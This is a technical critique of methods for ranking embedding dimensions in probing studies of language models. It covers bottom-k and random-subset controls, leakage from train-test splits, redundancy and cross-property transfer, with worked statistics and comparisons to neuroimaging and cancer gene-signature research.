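Karwa and Singh describe BERT's accuracy of 0.5975 for factuality as approximately random, but it is 3.9 standard errors above chance. Guessing would do that well less than once in 10,000 tries. BERT's accuracy for quantity is 5.7 standard errors above chance. GPT-2's accuracies for factuality and quantity and MPNet's for polarity are all more than seven standard errors above chance. For MPNet on polarity, the 100 lowest-ranked dimensions recover 39% of the full probe's gain over chance.

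GPT-2's result for factuality shows that information can be concentrated in the top-ranked dimensions and still be present in the lowest-ranked ones. The highest-ranked dimension alone passed the 95% threshold, yet the lowest 100 scored 0.68.

The lowest-ranked dimensions can score above chance together even if the ranking is in the right order, because weak signals add up. If 100 dimensions have independent noise and equal class separation, their best combination separates the classes √100 = 10 times as well as each one alone. BERT's 0.6425 for quantity could therefore come from 100 dimensions that each score only about 51.5% alone, and 400 sentences are too few to distinguish such a dimension from one with no information.

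### Scores below chance

The lowest score in the table is GPT-2's 0.3575 for synonyms, 5.7 standard errors below chance. A probe with no information would score about 0.5, so something in the procedure must be pushing this one towards wrong answers. Judging from the numbers, there are two likely causes, which the study's code could confirm or rule out.

One possible explanation is that near-identical sentences with opposite labels ended up on different sides of the train-test split. For example, "The music was calming" (label 0) and "The music was soothing" (label 1) have very similar vectors, which should show no consistent difference in the lowest-ranked dimensions. If the first sentence is in the training set, the probe learns, to some extent, to answer 0 for similar vectors, so it will tend to answer 0 for the second sentence, which is wrong. If the split assigned individual sentences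 at random, about 80% of test sentences would have the other sentence in their pair in the training set.

This effect can be large. When both halves of a pair are in the training set, their opposite labels nearly cancel out, so the probe learns mainly from sentences whose twins are in the test set. With 100 dimensions, 1,600 training sentences, identical vectors within each pair and no real signal, a least-squares probe would have a test accuracy of about 0.33 by a rough calculation, which is close to GPT-2's score for synonyms.

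Similar failures are well known in neuroimaging, where researchers train classifiers on brain activity. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives a minimal example. An experiment has four runs, each presenting conditions A and B once. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. The measurement depends only on presentation order. It is 10 for whichever condition comes first and 20 for the other, so A and B both average 15.

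If we hold out a run in which A came first and train on the other three, the training values are 10, 20 and 20 for A and 20, 10 and 10 for B, so the classifier learns that A is higher. In the held-out run A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run we hold out, so accuracy is 0%. Holding out two runs at a time, one with each order, brings accuracy back to 50%. Görgen and colleagues mention that the same problem occurs when patients and their matched controls are in different partitions, and splitting sentence pairs between partitions would be another case.

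Divided pairs can't easily explain the control set, whose pairs consist of unrelated sentences. Its three scores are nevertheless all below 0.5. Here the likelier cause is that the ranking was based on all the sentences, including the test ones. For a given dimension, let D be the difference between the two class means. With 80% of the sentences in the training set and both classes equally common in each part,

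D(all) = 0.8 × D(train) + 0.2 × D(test)

A dimension that ranks at the bottom when the ranking is computed on all the sentences has D(all) close to zero, so D(test) is about −4 × D(train). Any small difference the probe learns from the training sentences is therefore reversed in the test sentences.

If D(all) were exactly zero in 100 independent dimensions, a probe would score about 0.33. Selecting dimensions by rank lowers accuracy less. In BERT's control set, every dimension had the same Wilcoxon p-value, so most of the order depended on mutual information. For the 100 dimensions with the lowest ten-bin mutual information out of 768 that contain no signal, a rough calculation gives an expected accuracy of 0.44. The three models' actual scores average 0.437.

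Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found the same mechanism in simulations. They generated 500 datasets without signal and compared each one's accuracy with the spread of the correlations between its features and the label. Accuracy was lower when the spread was narrower (r = 0.73), and it tended to fall below 50% when the correlations were closer to zero than expected by chance. This happened because correlations in the training data tended to change sign in the test data, for example from 0.1 to −0.1.

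Snoek and colleagues predicted gender from brain scans, with brain size as a confound. When they removed the effect of brain size from the whole dataset before splitting it, some accuracies fell significantly below chance. The below-chance scores disappeared when they estimated the correction separately within each round of cross-validation.

Researchers have described other causes of below-chance accuracy that seem less likely here. *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* (2016) reports cross-validated accuracies well below chance with small samples and weak effects, but 1,600 training sentences is not a small sample for 100 dimensions. The structure of some datasets also makes certain classifiers fail. In *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020), a naive Bayes classifier never exceeded 50% on three synthetic datasets, and it scored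 0% on all three when each example was held out in turn.

A score well below chance does not mean that the dimensions hold hidden information about the property. Reversing the answers of GPT-2's synonym probe would give 64% accuracy, but if the low score comes from splitting sentence pairs between the training and test sets, that advantage would disappear on sentences whose partners were not in the training set.

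Both suspected biases lower the scores of uninformative dimensions, which also makes the control easier to pass. If these dimensions average 0.44 instead of 0.5, BERT's seemingly harmless 0.5425 for definiteness is about four standard errors above that average. The scores above 0.55 may also understate how much information the lowest-ranked dimensions hold.

To avoid both biases, researchers should keep the two sentences of a pair on the same side of the split and compute the ranking from the training sentences alone. They can then test the procedure as Görgen and colleagues recommend, by running the same analysis on data for which they know the answer. For sentence pairs, they could swap the two labels in a random half of the pairs, so that the order no longer means anything, and repeat the split, ranking and probe many times. The results would show what scores this procedure produces by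 chance and how much they vary.

### A subset selected to be poor

Even with a clean split, the bottom-k subset is not a neutral null, because it consists of the dimensions ranked lowest. A crude ranking can therefore pass this control. A neutral null would be a subset chosen without regard to the property.

Suppose 600 of 768 dimensions are equally informative and the other 168 carry no information. A ranking that puts those 168 last and orders the rest at random would pass a bottom-k control at k = 100, even though its top-ranked dimensions are no better than the rest of the 600. This is a realistic worry when many dimensions carry information. In the medical models that Vankadaru and colleagues studied, random neurons did as well as the top-ranked ones once the subsets reached about 300 neurons.

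Passing the bottom-k control therefore shows only that the ranking is better than its reverse. Karwa and Singh go further, concluding that their score validly measures whether a dimension encodes relevant information because 100 low-ranked dimensions consistently did worse than far fewer high-ranked ones. The unequal sizes make the comparison more convincing, since the bottom subset had the advantage in number. But a ranking can beat its reverse without beating a random order. The top and bottom subsets also need the same type of probe, because Antverg and Belinkov found that a reversed ranking can outperform the original if it has the better probe.

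The lowest-ranked dimensions may also have a smaller scale than the others, since ranking by the difference between class means favours dimensions with large values. If dimension 4 of the toy table were divided by 1,000, it would still separate the classes perfectly, but its difference in means would drop from 1.2 to 0.0012. A probe would need a weight 1,000 times as large to use it, which a penalty on large weights might prevent. The probe could then score at chance on dimensions that contain information about the class.

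The remedy is to standardize each dimension before training the probe by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, as Vankadaru and colleagues do. Scale should matter less in Karwa and Singh's ranking, because rescaling a dimension changes neither the result of the Wilcoxon test nor the mutual information computed with equal-sized bins.

A more basic problem is that a dimension can be useless alone but valuable in combination. Let s be +1 when the property is present and −1 when it is absent, and let n be noise that is unrelated to s. Suppose that two dimensions have the values

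x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

x₂ alone says nothing about the property. However, x₁ − x₂ = s, so a linear probe that sees both dimensions can subtract the noise and make no errors. The benefit depends on how large the noise is. If n is normally distributed with mean zero, the best possible accuracies are:

| Standard deviation of n | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | 52% | 50% | 100% |

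A one-at-a-time ranking puts x₂ last, tied with dimensions that carry no information. When the noise has a standard deviation of 2, x₁ would probably rank much higher, so the bottom-k subset would include x₂ without x₁. The control would then pass, even though adding x₂ to x₁ raises accuracy from 69% to 100%. When the standard deviation is 20, x₁ also looks nearly useless on its own and may join x₂ at the bottom. In that case the bottom-k probe scores 100% and the control correctly fails. The control can detect information that several dimensions carry jointly only if the subset includes all of them.

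Guyon and Elisseeff construct a similar case to show the risk of discarding the least promising variables before training a classifier. Their two classes form identical elongated clouds of points, tilted diagonally, whose centres differ along only one axis. The variable on the other axis can't separate the classes alone, but adding it to the useful variable improves the separation.

A ranking by the weights of one linear probe would handle x₁ and x₂ better, because a probe that computes x₁ − x₂ gives them weights of equal size and opposite sign. For any ranking, researchers can look for useful dimensions that it placed low by deleting the bottom k from the full representation and training a new probe on the rest. If accuracy falls, the deleted dimensions were contributing to it. In the x₁ and x₂ example, with a noise standard deviation of 2, deleting x₂ lowers accuracy from 100% to 69%.

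### Removing the top-ranked dimensions

The top-k subset and the bottom-k control both leave out the middle of the ranking. For factuality in BERT, Karwa and Singh tested the top four dimensions and the bottom 100, which leaves 664 in neither set. A probe trained on everything except the top k includes them. Comparing its accuracy with A(full) shows whether the top-ranked dimensions are necessary for decoding the property. The bottom-k control can't show this because it only tests whether the property can be decoded from the lowest-ranked dimensions.

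The two tests can seem to conflict. The toy ranking passes the bottom-k control at k = 1, but deleting dimension 4 does not reduce accuracy, because dimension 1 duplicates it.

A ranking may still be valid if deleting its top-ranked dimensions hardly lowers accuracy, because redundant dimensions can provide the same information. Vankadaru and colleagues suggest that this redundancy is why removing a neuron may make little difference in their models. Such a result is evidence that the top-ranked dimensions are not unique, but it doesn't show whether they are the most informative.

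If deleting the top k dimensions lowers the probe's accuracy, the relevant figure is how much larger the drop is than the drop from deleting k dimensions at random, because random deletion may also lower accuracy.

A series of deletions gives more information than a single one. Researchers can delete the top 10 dimensions, then 50, 100 and so on, training a new probe each time, and record how many they must remove before accuracy falls to chance. A small number means the information is concentrated near the top of the ranking. A large number means either that the information is redundant or that the ranking has put useful dimensions too low.

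Re-ranking the remaining dimensions after each deletion can separate these last two explanations. This matters most for greedy selection and L1 weights, which can put a perfect duplicate of the best dimension at the very bottom. Once the best dimension is deleted, a new ranking would move its duplicate to the top.

Karwa and Singh did not test a probe with the top-ranked dimensions deleted, but their bottom-k scores give a rough lower limit for how it would score, because the lowest-ranked dimensions would remain. For factuality in GPT-2, the bottom 100 dimensions alone score about 0.68, so a well-trained probe on the 767 dimensions left after deleting the top-ranked one should score at least about that.

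## Random subsets of the same size

If a ranking is in the right order, its top k dimensions should be more informative than k dimensions picked at random. In the random-k baseline, researchers test this directly by training the same kind of probe on many random subsets of k dimensions and seeing where the top-k subset's accuracy falls among the results. A high top-k accuracy doesn't show that the ranking beats random selection, because almost any subset of that size might do as well. The bottom-k control doesn't show it either, since it only compares a ranking with its reverse.

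### Random gene signatures

Cancer research shows what can go wrong without this baseline. A gene signature is a set of genes whose activity in a tumour predicts how the disease will develop. Many studies argued that a biological mechanism matters in human cancer because genes linked to it predicted patients' survival. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) reports that three signatures with no plausible connection to cancer also predicted survival in 295 patients. One of these signatures captured the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells.

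They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. Twenty-eight of the 47 were not significantly better than random, and 11 did worse than the median random set. Over 90% of the random sets with more than 100 genes predicted survival at p < 0.05.

Published and random signatures both predicted survival mainly because they tracked how fast a tumour's cells divide, which itself predicts survival. Of the measured genes, 58% correlated with an index of cell division. When Venet and colleagues adjusted the data for that index, nearly all the predictive power of both kinds of signature disappeared. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature did not eliminate this effect, because the remaining genes still tracked cell division. They conclude that a set of genes should be judged by whether it predicts survival better than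 random sets do.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that a random set that works in one group of patients will fail in others. That is true of a set chosen because it happened to work, but most large random sets worked without being selected this way. The result also held in a second group of patients, where only about 30% of the published signatures did better than 95% of random sets.

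Some signatures do pass this test. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a set of 36 genes, selected from a pool of 225, that outperformed most of more than five million random signatures. Each of these came from applying the same selection procedure to 225 random genes. This is a good design because the selection procedure alone could make a random pool look predictive.

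### Running the comparison

For a ranking of d dimensions and a chosen k, the procedure is:

1. Train a probe on the top k dimensions and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.
2. Draw B random subsets of k dimensions.
3. Train the same type of probe on each, with the same training sentences, scaling and tuning, and measure its accuracy on the same test sentences.
4. Count b, the number of random subsets that do at least as well as the top-k subset.
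5. Report the top-k subset's percentile, which is the share of random subsets it beats, and the p-value (1 + b)/(B + 1).
6. Repeat for several values of k.

The ranking must not use the test sentences, or the top-k subset will have an advantage that the random ones lack.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the formula adds one to both the numerator and the denominator. If the ranking is no better than chance, the top-k subset is one more random draw, equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the order. The probability that b or fewer draws are ahead of it is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1). The common shortcut b/B is too small and can be zero. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, a ranking passes under the shortcut when b is 0 or 1. A ranking no better than chance does so in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5% instead of 5%.

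With B random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws and reaching 0.001 takes at least 999. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of methods for comparing neural populations, has a layout worth copying. It ranks neurons by five different criteria and evaluates the top, the bottom and a random selection side by side at 14 population sizes, with extra sizes from 1 to 20 neurons. But it uses ten random draws per size, which is enough to plot a mean and a spread, while a p-value based on them could not fall below 1/11, or about 0.09.

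Sampling is unnecessary at k = 1, because one can train a separate probe on each dimension. Karwa and Singh found that a single dimension of GPT-2 was enough for factuality, definiteness and voice. Training 768 one-dimensional probes for each property would show how many other dimensions are also enough.

Some studies report a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the selected subset exceeds the random mean. A z-score can mislead when the random scores are skewed. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that classifies particle collisions and identified six of its 16 attention heads as responsible for most of its performance. Those six reached an AUROC of 0.953. Across 200 random sets of six heads, the mean AUROC was 0.869 with a standard deviation of 0.125, and eight sets did at least as well as the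 selected one.

The selected heads are at the 96th percentile of the random sets, with a p-value of 9/201, or 0.045, but their z-score is only 0.67. The z-score is low because a few random sets did very badly and inflated the standard deviation. The percentile doesn't depend on how badly those sets did.

A high percentile also doesn't show that a subset is unique. BERT has about 2 × 10²² subsets of ten dimensions, so a subset that beats 99.9% of them still ranks below about 2 × 10¹⁹ others.

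The result also depends on which neurons the random subsets are drawn from. When a ranking covers all the layers of a model, its top neurons may come mostly from a few informative layers. They can then outperform random subsets of the whole model just because they come from better layers. To test whether the ranking also identifies the right neurons within those layers, each random subset should contain the same number of neurons from each layer as the top-k subset.

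Random subsets can also be matched to the top-k subset by variance. One way is to sort the dimensions into ten groups by variance and draw as many from each group as the top-k subset has in that group. This prevents a ranking from beating the random subsets only because it avoids dimensions that hardly vary. A ranking that beats unmatched subsets but not matched ones may still be useful, but one could have chosen an equally good subset knowing only each dimension's layer or variance.

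### Why random subsets catch up

As k grows, random subsets become harder to beat. Suppose a share p of the dimensions is informative. Each random pick misses the informative ones with probability 1 − p, so k picks all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that a random subset contains at least one informative dimension is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 5% of features are predictive on their own, a random set of 25 has a 0.72 chance of containing at least one of them, and a random set of 100 has a 0.99 chance. These figures allow repeats, and drawing without repeats makes the chance slightly higher. In the breast cancer data, 26% of single genes predicted survival at p < 0.05, so 95% of random sets of ten genes would contain at least one such gene.

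One informative dimension is enough only if it carries the whole signal. If the informative dimensions each carry a weak signal with independent noise, accuracy depends on how many of them the subset contains. The table compares the two cases for 768 dimensions, 38 (5%) of them informative. In the strong case, each informative dimension separates the classes perfectly. In the weak case, each gives 69% accuracy on its own. The table shows the best accuracy a probe could reach, on average, and the top-k subset comes from a perfect ranking.

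| k | Chance of at least one informative dimension | Random subset, strong signals | Random subset, weak signals | Top-k subset, weak signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 61% | 54% | 87% |
| 25 | 0.72 | 86% | 67% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| 400 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 100% |

With strong signals, even a perfect ranking no longer beats random subsets at k = 100. With weak signals, it still leads by 15 percentage points at k = 100, but the gap nearly closes by k = 400. When a ranking ties with random subsets at large k, accuracy at that k can't distinguish a good order from a bad one, so the tie doesn't show that the order is wrong.

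### Selected and random neurons as detectors of false answers

Derogar Odolou and colleagues report a clear example of a ranking that passes the bottom-k control but fails the comparison with random subsets. For each of three models, they collected 4,000 true and 4,000 false answers to factual prompts. They recorded neuron activations in all layers at the last prompt token and ranked the neurons by their NeuroActiSep score. They used three-fold cross-validation, ranking the neurons and training the probe on two thirds of the data and testing on the remaining third in each fold. They kept all prompts about the same fact in the same third.

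Every subset had as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. For Mistral, that is 4,096, or about 0.9% of its neurons. The comparison included the top and bottom of the ranking, 50 random subsets from across all layers, and a set of neurons with high variance but low scores. The last set is a control for the possibility that the lowest-ranked neurons fail only because their values hardly change. The table gives the AUROCs.

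| Neurons | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random (mean of 50 draws) | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| High variance, low score | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

Random neurons did slightly better than the highest-ranked ones in every model. The random draws varied so little that the highest-ranked neurons were roughly two, three and five standard deviations below the random mean. A reader who saw only the first and last rows would miss this and conclude that the ranking had found the neurons that matter, because the lowest-ranked neurons are close to chance and the bottom-k control passes in all three models.

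The ranking does contain some information. The high-variance control comes from the lower half of the ranking and does much worse than random neurons, so the score succeeds in pushing many poor neurons down. What it doesn't do, at this subset size, is find neurons at the top that are better than an ordinary mixture. (Scale may explain part of the gap, since these probes used unstandardized features with an L2 penalty.)

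The selected neurons may have done worse than random ones because many of them carry the same information. The score rates each neuron separately, so neurons that duplicate each other can all rank highly. Most of the selected neurons were in the upper layers, and Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that neurons there may overlap in what they predict. Random subsets are spread over all layers, so they would contain fewer near-duplicates.

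The ranking did better with smaller subsets. The researchers took the top 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 neurons and trained new probes on two other question sets, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. At each size, they compared the selected neurons with 250 random subsets that matched them layer by layer.

On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random mean at every size in all three models, with the largest advantage at the smallest sizes. On TruthfulQA, they beat it at sizes up to 64 neurons in Mistral, slightly at sizes up to 128 in Llama, and at no size in Qwen. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so its scores are noisier. The random mean is also an easy standard, because a worthless ranking would beat it about half the time. The 250 draws per size could have been used to compute percentiles and p-values as low as 0.004.

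Vankadaru and colleagues found the same pattern with a different ranking. They scored each neuron by its own AUROC, counting neurons that are lower for false answers as equally useful. Their selected and random neurons came from the same layer, which makes the comparison layer-matched by design. The selected neurons led mainly below about 50 neurons, and the random ones caught up at around 300, which is 2 to 3% of the layer. At 500, hardly any difference was left:

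| Model | Best selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.002 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.007 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.863 | 0.858 | 0.004 |

Different rankings can also select sets of neurons that perform equally well but barely overlap. Vankadaru and colleagues measured each neuron by its raw activation and by its contribution to the layer's output. The resulting detectors were almost always within 0.003 AUROC of each other, but the two top-50 lists shared only one to four neurons.

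An older comparison shows the same convergence for grammar. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, trained classifiers to recognize parts of speech from small sets of BERT's neurons, averaging over all layers:

| Neurons | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by L2 probe weights | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ranked by difference in means | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
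| Random | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The advantage of the better ranking shrinks from 14 percentage points to 6. This gap understates the difference because accuracy is near its ceiling. At k = 100, random neurons still produce four times as many errors as the better ranking. Fan and colleagues interpret the good random scores as a sign that the classifier can memorize the task, so they use measures based on agreement between rankings instead. Redundancy would also explain those scores, in which case the classifier is using real information that many neurons share.

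### Redundancy

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) measured redundancy in image models by training linear probes on random subsets of neurons from the last layer before the output. In ResNet50, a random 20% of this layer's 2,048 neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy at sorting pictures into ten kinds of object. Five random draws gave very similar results, so the information must be spread throughout the layer.

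They explain this by comparing random neurons with principal components, the directions along which a layer's vectors vary most. Once k exceeded about 20% of the layer's neurons, a probe on k random neurons did about as well as one on the top k components. A direction that involves most of the neurons is partly reflected in each of their values, so a few hundred neurons are enough to reconstruct it.

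The medical models fit this account. Each answer's position along the first principal component alone gave AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.79, which is 80 to 98% of the best detector's gain over chance.

Redundancy depends on the property and the width of the layer. A random 10% of ResNet50's neurons was enough to retain 90% of its full accuracy on the ten kinds of object, but distinguishing 102 kinds of flower took 80%. A random-k baseline for one property therefore can't be used for another. When Nanda and colleagues retrained the network with only eight neurons in the layer, nearly all eight were necessary.

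Text embeddings, the vectors that search engines use to compare documents, show similar effects. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) found that keeping a quarter of the dimensions barely reduced performance, and that keeping the first dimensions or random ones made no real difference. For classification, cutting one model's embeddings from 3,584 dimensions to eight reduced performance slightly. They estimate that this model's classification embeddings vary in about 22 independent ways.

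Retrieval needs finer distinctions than classification, and its scores drop sooner. Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, compressed the same model's embeddings to 0.01% of their original size by reducing the number of dimensions and their numerical precision. The best compressed version kept 99.5% of the classification score but only 5.9% of the retrieval score.

In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita et al. (2025) dispute that redundancy is the cause. They deleted a random half of the embedding dimensions in six models, ten times each, and lost less than 10% of performance across 26 retrieval and classification tasks. If correlation between dimensions were the reason, reducing it should make deletion more harmful. They trained two models in a way that reduced it, and the share of performance retained after deletion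 hardly changed.

They propose instead that many dimensions lower performance. In one model, deleting any one of 430 of the 1,024 dimensions slightly raised the average classification score. If so, a random deletion would remove both helpful and harmful dimensions, and the effects would largely cancel.

This is a reason not to assume that redundancy explains every good random subset, but the evidence against redundancy is weaker than it looks. The average correlation between dimensions was only about 0.09 in one of the two models, but weak correlations between pairs are compatible with strong redundancy in subsets. If the correlation came entirely from one shared factor, a single dimension would share 9% of its variance with that factor, while the average of 100 dimensions would share 91%. Deleting any single dimension from the 1,024-dimensional model also changed the score by less than 0.001,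 as one would expect if other dimensions can make up for almost any loss.

### Where an ordering makes a difference

Some orderings clearly beat random ones. Matryoshka training, which many recent embedding models use, adjusts a model so that the first few dimensions work well on their own, as do the first few dozen, and so on. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) compares the first k dimensions of three such models with the first k after shuffling and with the last k. It measures how often a text's nearest neighbours belong to the same category as the text. The trained order beat both controls, and its advantage peaked at small k. At full size the advantage is zero because every order includes all the dimensions.

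Nanda and colleagues tested an image model trained in the same way, but its first neurons were better than random ones only in very small subsets. As the subsets grew, random subsets of neurons from ordinary models soon did as well.

*Worse than Random* (Rajabinasab, Houle and colleagues, 2026) applied the baseline to unsupervised feature selection, the task of choosing the most useful variables in a dataset without using labels. The study compared eight methods with 100 random selections on 23 datasets, covering gene activity, images, speech and other data, and evaluated the selected features with five classifiers and with clustering. No method was significantly better than random overall. Across all comparisons, a method scored more than two standard deviations below the random mean in 34% of cases and more than two above it in 21%.

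The result shows that researchers can compare methods with one another for years without noticing that a random choice does just as well. It doesn't show that rankings of a language model's dimensions are no better than random, because those rankings use the labels and so have an easier task than these methods.

Several methods did badly on images, probably because they picked many neighbouring pixels with nearly the same values, while a random selection covered the whole picture. Two of them clearly beat random selection on madelon, probably because this artificial dataset has a few relevant variables hidden among many irrelevant ones.

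Rajabinasab and colleagues also found that the scores of random selections varied more when the selections included fewer variables. With small subsets, the best and worst of 100 draws could differ by as much as 0.2 in average score. When subsets are small, a good ranking can therefore improve most on random selection, but a single random draw is also least reliable as a baseline.

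## Cross-property transfer: dimensions chosen for other properties

The top-ranked dimensions for negation can outperform random subsets without being specific to negation, because they may do just as well on tense or voice. Cross-property transfer tests for this by training a new probe for one property on the dimensions that rank highest for another.

### The transfer matrix

Let A(p, q) be the test accuracy on property p of a new probe that sees only the k dimensions ranked highest for property q. With p as the row and q as the column, these accuracies form a transfer matrix. The diagonal entries, A(p, p), are the ordinary top-k accuracies. The others show how well each property can be decoded from borrowed dimensions. A simple specificity score for property p is

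specificity(p) = A(p, p) − average of A(p, q) over all q ≠ p

Averaging this over all properties gives one score for the ranking method. Every entry must use the same k, since a larger subset usually holds more information. In this invented example, k is 25:

| Property tested | Negation's dimensions | Polarity's dimensions | Tense's dimensions | Random dimensions (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
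| Polarity | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Tense | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The specificity score for negation is 0.95 − 0.845 = 0.105. The other entries are hard to interpret without the last column, which gives the accuracy of random dimensions and isn't part of the matrix. Negation's dimensions reach 0.86 on tense, only 0.01 above random. Polarity's dimensions score just slightly higher on negation (0.88), but that is 0.08 above random. Transfer is therefore better measured by the excess over random, A(p, q) − R(p), where R(p) is the mean accuracy on p of random subsets of size k.

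### Borrowed dimensions in three models

Karwa and Singh tested each property with nine borrowed sets of 25 dimensions. The table gives the best of the nine in each case.

| Property tested | BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Tense, 0.9650 | Negation, 0.9975 | Quantity, 0.8875 |
| Polarity | Negation, 0.8950 | Quantity, 0.8300 | Negation, 0.9575 |
| Quantity | Intensifier, 0.9025 | Polarity, 0.9300 | Negation and polarity, 0.8525 |
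| Negation | Tense, 0.9100 | Intensifier, 0.9475 | Factuality, 0.8900 |
| Tense | Control, 0.9150 | Definiteness, 0.7525 | Quantity, 0.8425 |
| Intensifier | Quantity, 0.8550 | Definiteness, 0.9600 | Quantity, 0.6825 |
| Definiteness | Intensifier, 0.8425 | Intensifier, 0.9400 | Intensifier, 0.6750 |
| Voice | Definiteness, 0.8400 | Intensifier, 0.9900 | Definiteness, 0.6225 |
| Synonym | Quantity, 0.6175 | Intensifier, 0.5350 | Tense, 0.5650 |
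| Control | Voice, 0.5325 | Voice, 0.5450 | Tense, 0.5175 |

They conclude that their score finds dimensions specific to each property, because borrowed dimensions generally did worse than a property's own. But they compared 25 borrowed dimensions with between 1 and 392 of the property's own, depending on how many it needed to reach 95% of the full probe's accuracy.

There are 27 comparisons, excluding the control set. In eight, the property's own set was larger, so its better accuracy is only weak evidence of specificity. In the other 19, it had 25 dimensions or fewer. It beat every borrowed set in 12 of these, which is real evidence of specificity. In the remaining seven, the best borrowed set also passed the 95% threshold. Five of those seven are in GPT-2, where negation's dimensions reached 0.9975 on factuality and the full representation reached 1.0000.

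Only one comparison happens to use equal numbers of dimensions. For definiteness, BERT needed 25 dimensions from the property's own ranking, which scored at least 0.898, while the best set of 25 chosen for another property scored 0.8425. This comparison is still slightly uneven, because the definiteness ranking had used the test sentences, which favours its dimensions, while taking the best of nine sets favours those chosen for other properties. If nine sets are equally good and their scores vary independently, the best will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean.

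Karwa and Singh point out that negation's dimensions were the best borrowed set for polarity in BERT, at 0.895. They read this as a sign of shared meaning, since negative sentiment is often expressed through negation. This is plausible, and negation's dimensions were also the best borrowed set for polarity in MPNet. However, if all nine sets were equally useful, negation's would still come first one time in nine by chance. The relation also doesn't appear in reverse, since polarity's dimensions were not the best borrowed set for negation in any of the three models.

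The result for tense in BERT is a stronger reason for caution, because the best borrowed dimensions came from the control set, which has no signal. These 25 nearly arbitrary dimensions reached an accuracy of 0.915, which is 83% of the full probe's gain over chance, and did better than the dimensions chosen for eight other properties. Borrowed dimensions can therefore reach an accuracy of about 0.9 without any shared meaning between the properties. To support their reading of polarity, Karwa and Singh would need to show that negation's dimensions beat random sets of 25.

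### Why transfer can be high

There are at least four explanations for high transfer, and each calls for a different test.

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The two properties are related | Check whether q's dimensions beat random ones on p but not on unrelated properties, using sentences with balanced confounds |
| The two labels share a confound, such as length | Balance the confound across labels and repeat; also train a probe on the confound alone |
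| A few dimensions are informative about almost everything, or have very large values | Delete them from every subset and retrain; standardize all dimensions |
| The information is redundant | Compare with random subsets of the same size |

Sentence length is an obvious possible explanation for the transfer in Karwa and Singh's data, since the second sentence is longer in their examples for negation, factuality, intensifier and voice. In GPT-2, for three of these four properties, the best-performing set of dimensions chosen for a different property came from another of the four.

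But this pattern is weaker than it looks. Three of the nine possible donors for each property are in the same group, so across three models we would expect about 4 matches in 12 by chance, and there are exactly 4. Length alone is also a poor predictor when sentences vary in length. If lengths are roughly normal with a standard deviation of σ words, and the second sentences are δ words longer on average, the best accuracy from length alone is

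Φ(δ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With one extra word and σ = 1, this is 69%. To reach 0.9975 with one extra word, σ would have to be below 0.2, so that nearly all sentences with the same label had the same length. Length can therefore hardly be the whole explanation for GPT-2's result on factuality. The two properties may share some other surface feature, such as an added function word ("not" in one case, "could be" in the other).

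A probe trained on word count alone would show how much length contributes. A more thorough fix is to write equal numbers of short and long sentences for each label, so that length no longer predicts the label. If transfer from negation to factuality then falls to the level of random dimensions, the two properties shared a confound, but if it stays high, length was not responsible.

A few generally useful dimensions would produce a different pattern in the matrix, because a subset that contains them does well on many properties. GPT-2's intensifier dimensions fit this pattern, as they were the best borrowed set for definiteness, negation, voice and synonyms, four of the nine properties they could have helped with. Researchers can look for such subsets by averaging the excess over random down each column. A high average means the dimensions are useful in general, while a single high entry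 suggests a relation between two properties.

Very large values can turn a dimension into a measure of sentence length. Suppose the first token of every sentence has the value 3,000 in some dimension and the other tokens have values near zero. Averaging over tokens, as Karwa and Singh do, then gives about 600 for a five-token sentence and 500 for a six-token one. Standardizing the dimension would stop its scale from dominating the ranking or the probe but would not remove the information about length, so researchers should also delete the dimension and retrain.

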